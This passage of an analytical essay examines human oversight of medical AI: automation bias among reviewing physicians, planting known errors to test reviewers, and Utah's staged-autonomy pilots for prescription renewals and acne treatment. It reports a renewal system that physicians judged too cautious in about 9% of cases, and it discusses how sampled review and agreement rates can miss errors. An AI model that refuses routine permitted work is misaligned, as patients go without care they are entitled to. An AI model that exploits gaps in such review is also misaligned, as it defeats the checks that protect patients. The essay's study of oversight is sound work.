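Whether physicians saw the model's answer before or after giving their own made no significant difference to the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the model's answer first scored about nine percentage points higher. This counts against having physicians answer first, but not decisively. The model was usually right and the researchers had planted no errors, so following it was a good strategy. A physician's own first answer would be more valuable in cases where the model was wrong, which the trial was not designed to test separately.

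The model's response sometimes made physicians' answers worse. When physicians answered first and then saw the response, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

The physicians' answers also influenced the model, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the model answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses, even if the clinician sees the model's answer only later.

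### Sources, explanations and planted errors

With links from each claim to its source, reviewers can do the first of Ashoo's steps faster and would spot an invented brain scan at once. Links help less with the other two steps. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of GPT-5 and two older models, which found that evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the content of the models' medical assessments. A conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is right. Links may also discourage checking. Ryser and colleagues cite research showing that people trust answers more when they include references, even fabricated ones, and that this trust usually drops once people check the references. Links help only reviewers who follow them, and they can't show that the triage left out a question.

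*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Software that marks where the reviewer should look, as Bedi and colleagues tested for omissions, seems more promising.

Finally, a clinic could regularly plant known errors among the replies that nurses review. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. If a clinic planted one error in every 100 replies, a nurse reviewing a model that was wrong 1% of the time would see errors twice as often, which might keep her more alert. The software would have to stop any planted error she approved from reaching a patient. The benefit is still a guess, because the clinical trials described here used planted errors to study reviewers over a few cases, not to keep them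 vigilant for months.

The case for planting errors as a measurement is stronger. A clinic usually doesn't know how many real errors its nurses miss, but it knows how many it planted. If nurses catch 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. The clinic should also check how often nurses overturn correct replies, because a nurse who rejected every reply would catch every planted error. The planted errors need to resemble the dangerous ones, including omissions, which are easy to create by deleting part of a good reply, such as the question about how quickly a patient's headache came on.

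## How live medical services decide when to reduce human review

A few medical services have adopted staged autonomy, in which a clinician first approves every decision, later checks every decision after it has taken effect, and finally checks only a sample. Utah has the most detailed public record of this approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend specific state rules so that a company can test a product for a limited time. None of the medical services the office has approved does triage, but each agreement had to specify how much evidence justifies less review.

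### Prescription renewals

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The patient confirms their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a physician. It can renew only about 190 listed drugs, and it is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

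The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

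The first-stage benchmarks are how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement sets no passing thresholds for them, and none measures whether patients were harmed. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

The state has since tightened the condition for leaving the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, although 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. Fierce Healthcare's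 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, said many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system sent the other 28% to a physician, and the physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. The table converts these figures to shares of all cases.

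| System's decision | Physician's view | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6.5% |
| Send to a physician | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Send to a physician | Too cautious | 8.7% |

The physicians disagreed with the system in about 15% of cases, more often because it was too cautious than too lax. They thought roughly 26% of all cases needed a person's attention, and the system had picked out three quarters of those. This is decent evidence that it could distinguish doubtful requests from routine ones.

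When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually agreed with the system. If a recommendation counts as sound when either physician accepted it, agreement rises from 91% to 97%, and the share of doubtful cases that the system caught rises to about 90%. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician rechecked the approved renewals and would presumably have objected to some of them.

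Other features of the review probably made the system look better than it was. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. The physicians were judging recommendations the system had already made, which can lead to automation bias. They also relied on the information the system had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known about it.

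The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Some tuning may be sensible, because needless referrals delay medicine. But unless the system gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of case, loosening the threshold to approve more of the 8.7% will also approve some of the 19.3% that physicians wanted to see.

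About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as posing a minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to mislead the system might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

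### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a physician has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether new side effects or interactions have appeared. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said officials had in effect told members they had no say, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

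The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Physician review is a good answer only for the first stage, because the board was mainly worried about renewals that no physician reads beforehand, and those begin in the second stage.

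A stronger reply is that ordinary renewals are often not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks later, notes that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. If the fair comparison is with the care patients get now, the board's description of a renewal is too strict a standard. However, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that an expiring prescription also brings patients in for a visit, where a physician may notice other problems. An agreement rate for renewals would not measure the loss of those visits.

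According to the memorandum, the system's Surescripts data show which drugs a patient has collected but do not reliably show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a pregnancy. The office could have required Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to accept one of these options and to record the reason if they decline. A stricter rule would have shut out some of the patients the service might help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

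The office argued that this was safe enough because the list left out the drugs for which a full record matters most. This is only partly convincing, because the same memorandum gives statins and the diabetes drug metformin as examples of medicines for which recent test results are relevant, and both are on Doctronic's list.

The office proposed specific rules for the riskier drugs. Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Before renewing certain blood thinners, it should ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients on these drugs should also see a physician after about 90 days. Like a nurse's triage script, these rules specify which facts to collect, so the system doesn't have to detect that important information is missing.

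The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, and set up a working group with the board. In July, the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal, so Doctronic seems to have spent its first nine months under full human review. The first term of the agreement ended that month, and any extension required a new decision from the state.

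### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to patients in Utah who had no existing prescription. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with an app, which scores the acne and chooses from eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels. The service accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. It excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, and the app can't prescribe pills, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

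Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, lists two conditions for moving to the next stage. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. The app must also never miss a "hard stop", which is when a patient doesn't qualify for the drug and must be sent straight to a physician.

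The table compares Nolla and Doctronic with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a separate agreement described by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Service | Physician approves each case | Physician checks each case afterwards | Later checks | Published pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, since changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | None in the original agreement |
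| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% each month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

News reports differ on how often sampling will take place in Nolla's last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample of unstated size, while HealthDay (2026) reports that physicians will draw the sample monthly. Holland & Knight's summary of the agreement gives a minimum sample of 10%.

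The services' pass marks differ more than their review stages do. Doctronic's 91% agreement would have failed both Nolla's and Legion's tests, and the 97% it reached after second reviews would have passed only Nolla's. It makes sense for Nolla to set a lower pass mark for acne cream than Legion does for antidepressants, since a wrong cream mostly causes redness, dryness or peeling. It is harder to see why Doctronic, which renews blood thinners, started without a published pass mark.

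### How much a clean record proves

If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three. If none of the first 500 has one, it could be 0.6%. Either rate would be acceptable for dry skin, but missing emergencies in 0.6% of all triage patients would be more than five times the 0.11% limit in the earlier cost example.

The evidence on hard stops is even weaker, because only some patients have one. If ten of the first 100 patients are ineligible and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. The questionnaire may ask about pregnancy directly, which would make a miss unlikely, but ten correct catches are weak evidence on their own.

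An app could also reach the 95% pass mark by luck. If physicians would agree with it 93% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on its first 100 patients. Nolla has more evidence than these 100 cases. Its medical adviser told the Utah broadcaster KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla puts its agreement with doctors at over 96%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, but that figure is only slightly above the pass mark and comes from the company's internal tests.

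Once review falls to a 10% sample, it no longer protects most individual patients. If a service issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one of them is dangerous, the sample has a one in ten chance of including it, and the patient may have used the drug for weeks before the review. Sampling is better at detecting a general decline, such as a fall in agreement with reviewers after a software update. A service can accept this limitation if its errors are mild and reversible, but not if it does triage, where errors can do lasting harm overnight.

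### A supervised chatbot in Boston

The closest research counterpart is Brodeur and colleagues' test of Google's AMIE, in which a physician watched each of 100 patients chat with the software. This test is closer to triage than the Utah services are, because AMIE questioned patients about a new complaint. As it asked questions, AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses and of the information it still lacked, which could lead it to ask, for example, how fast a headache came on.

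The supervising physicians had to interrupt if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or advice that might do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never interrupted, which is encouraging, but the true share of chats that need interrupting could still be about 3%. AMIE could also have made errors without being interrupted, because the supervisors spoke to each patient afterwards and had instructions to correct mistakes then.

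AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Clinicians who did not know the source of the diagnoses and treatment plans rated AMIE's and the clinic's similar in overall quality, but rated the clinic's plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinic's staff had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the two sets of opinions were not independent. Neither they nor the patients received AMIE's treatment plans.

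The selection of patients limits the results more than the sample size does. The clinic had screened out emergencies, each patient had a single complaint and an appointment within five days, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. A hospital could reasonably use these results to justify supervising AMIE less when it takes histories before appointments, but they provide almost no evidence on whether AMIE would recognise a patient who shouldn't wait for an appointment.

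### Fixed limits and uncertainty signals

Before any patient uses the software, all these services limit what it may do. In Utah, it can choose only from a short list of drugs and treat only certain conditions. These limits exclude most of the patients at highest risk of harm, and most errors can be reversed if someone notices them in time. For renewals, a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so renewing is usually the right decision even before the software asks the patient any questions.

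Uncertainty about individual cases plays a smaller part in these decisions, at least in what the companies and the state have published. KDXU reports that Nolla's app refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low. Doctronic's agreement requires referral when a case is too complex or the information conflicts, and the company promises in its proposal that a language model will check every conversation. Neither service has published a threshold or shown how well its signal separates errors from correct answers. The online primary-care service that Saenz and colleagues studied did use a preset confidence threshold to separate its cases, but the study first excluded many difficult patients.

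The fixed limits are probably the main safeguard against serious harm. If Nolla's confidence signal failed completely, the app could still only prescribe an acne treatment. If Doctronic's system renewed every request, most patients would still get a drug and dose that a clinician had chosen for them. But Doctronic's signal is still useful, because physicians thought that about a quarter of its requests needed a person's attention even after the drug restrictions, and no list of permitted drugs could have identified which ones.

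Fixed limits also can't stop a narrow task from turning into triage. Doctronic's list includes rizatriptan, a migraine drug. Suppose a patient asks for a renewal and mentions that yesterday's headache was different from the usual ones. The request is within the rules, but the patient may have a brain bleed, and whether anyone finds out depends on the system's questions about symptoms. A rule that sends any new or different headache to a physician would help, as the proposed rules for blood thinners do, but someone has to think of each such rule in advance.

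A triage service can't borrow most of these limits. It could restrict itself to certain complaints, but it can't exclude emergencies, since finding them is its job. Utah's office says in its FAQ that it is less willing to test AI where errors do more harm and are harder to undo, and that its pilots have not included emergency or acute care. A triage service could still automate related tasks, such as booking appointments for patients a nurse has already assessed, though this would save less labour than automating the assessment.

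### Rules on oversight

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on it. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, but kept the requirement for independent review. Software that advises patients directly, or sends a prescription that no clinician has read, is not exempt.

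Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic regards its system as practising medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A company could therefore operate with the state's consent and without FDA intervention, even though neither has certified that its product works. Utah's agreements are explicitly not endorsements. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that medical AI should be licensed under common standards, as physicians are.

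Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article mentions automation bias. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a staged plan like Utah's could comply if the later stages kept enough oversight for the risk involved. The Act classes emergency patient triage systems and many medical devices as high-risk. Its requirements were originally due to apply to the triage systems in August 2026 and to the devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

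Both sets of rules rely on a person who can review the software's output, but experiments on automation bias suggest that this person may not review it properly. A regulator could ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, for example by testing them with planted ones. The agreement rates that Utah uses can't show this, because a physician who approves everything produces perfect agreement.

### Who answers for harm

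The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, said in a 2024 report that a physician who uses AI is responsible for any harm that results. This is reasonable when the physician reads each recommendation and can reject it, but it fits the later stages of Utah's pilots badly. In those stages physicians will review only 10% of prescriptions, so the other 90% will be issued under the name of a physician who hasn't read them.

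Utah has partly addressed this. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, but patients can still sue them. Holland & Knight notes that the newer agreements also don't protect against liability or change the professional standard of care. A court might therefore have to decide whether a physician was negligent in letting the AI prescribe under their name without reviewing its decision. If physicians expect to lose such cases, they will want to read every prescription, and the service will save them much less time.

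To put the cost of errors on the company rather than the patient, Utah now requires each company to insure itself or buy malpractice cover that includes errors by the AI, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm. Doctronic originally stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With both clauses in force, a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal could have had to bear nearly all of the cost. In its May memorandum, the state office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap.
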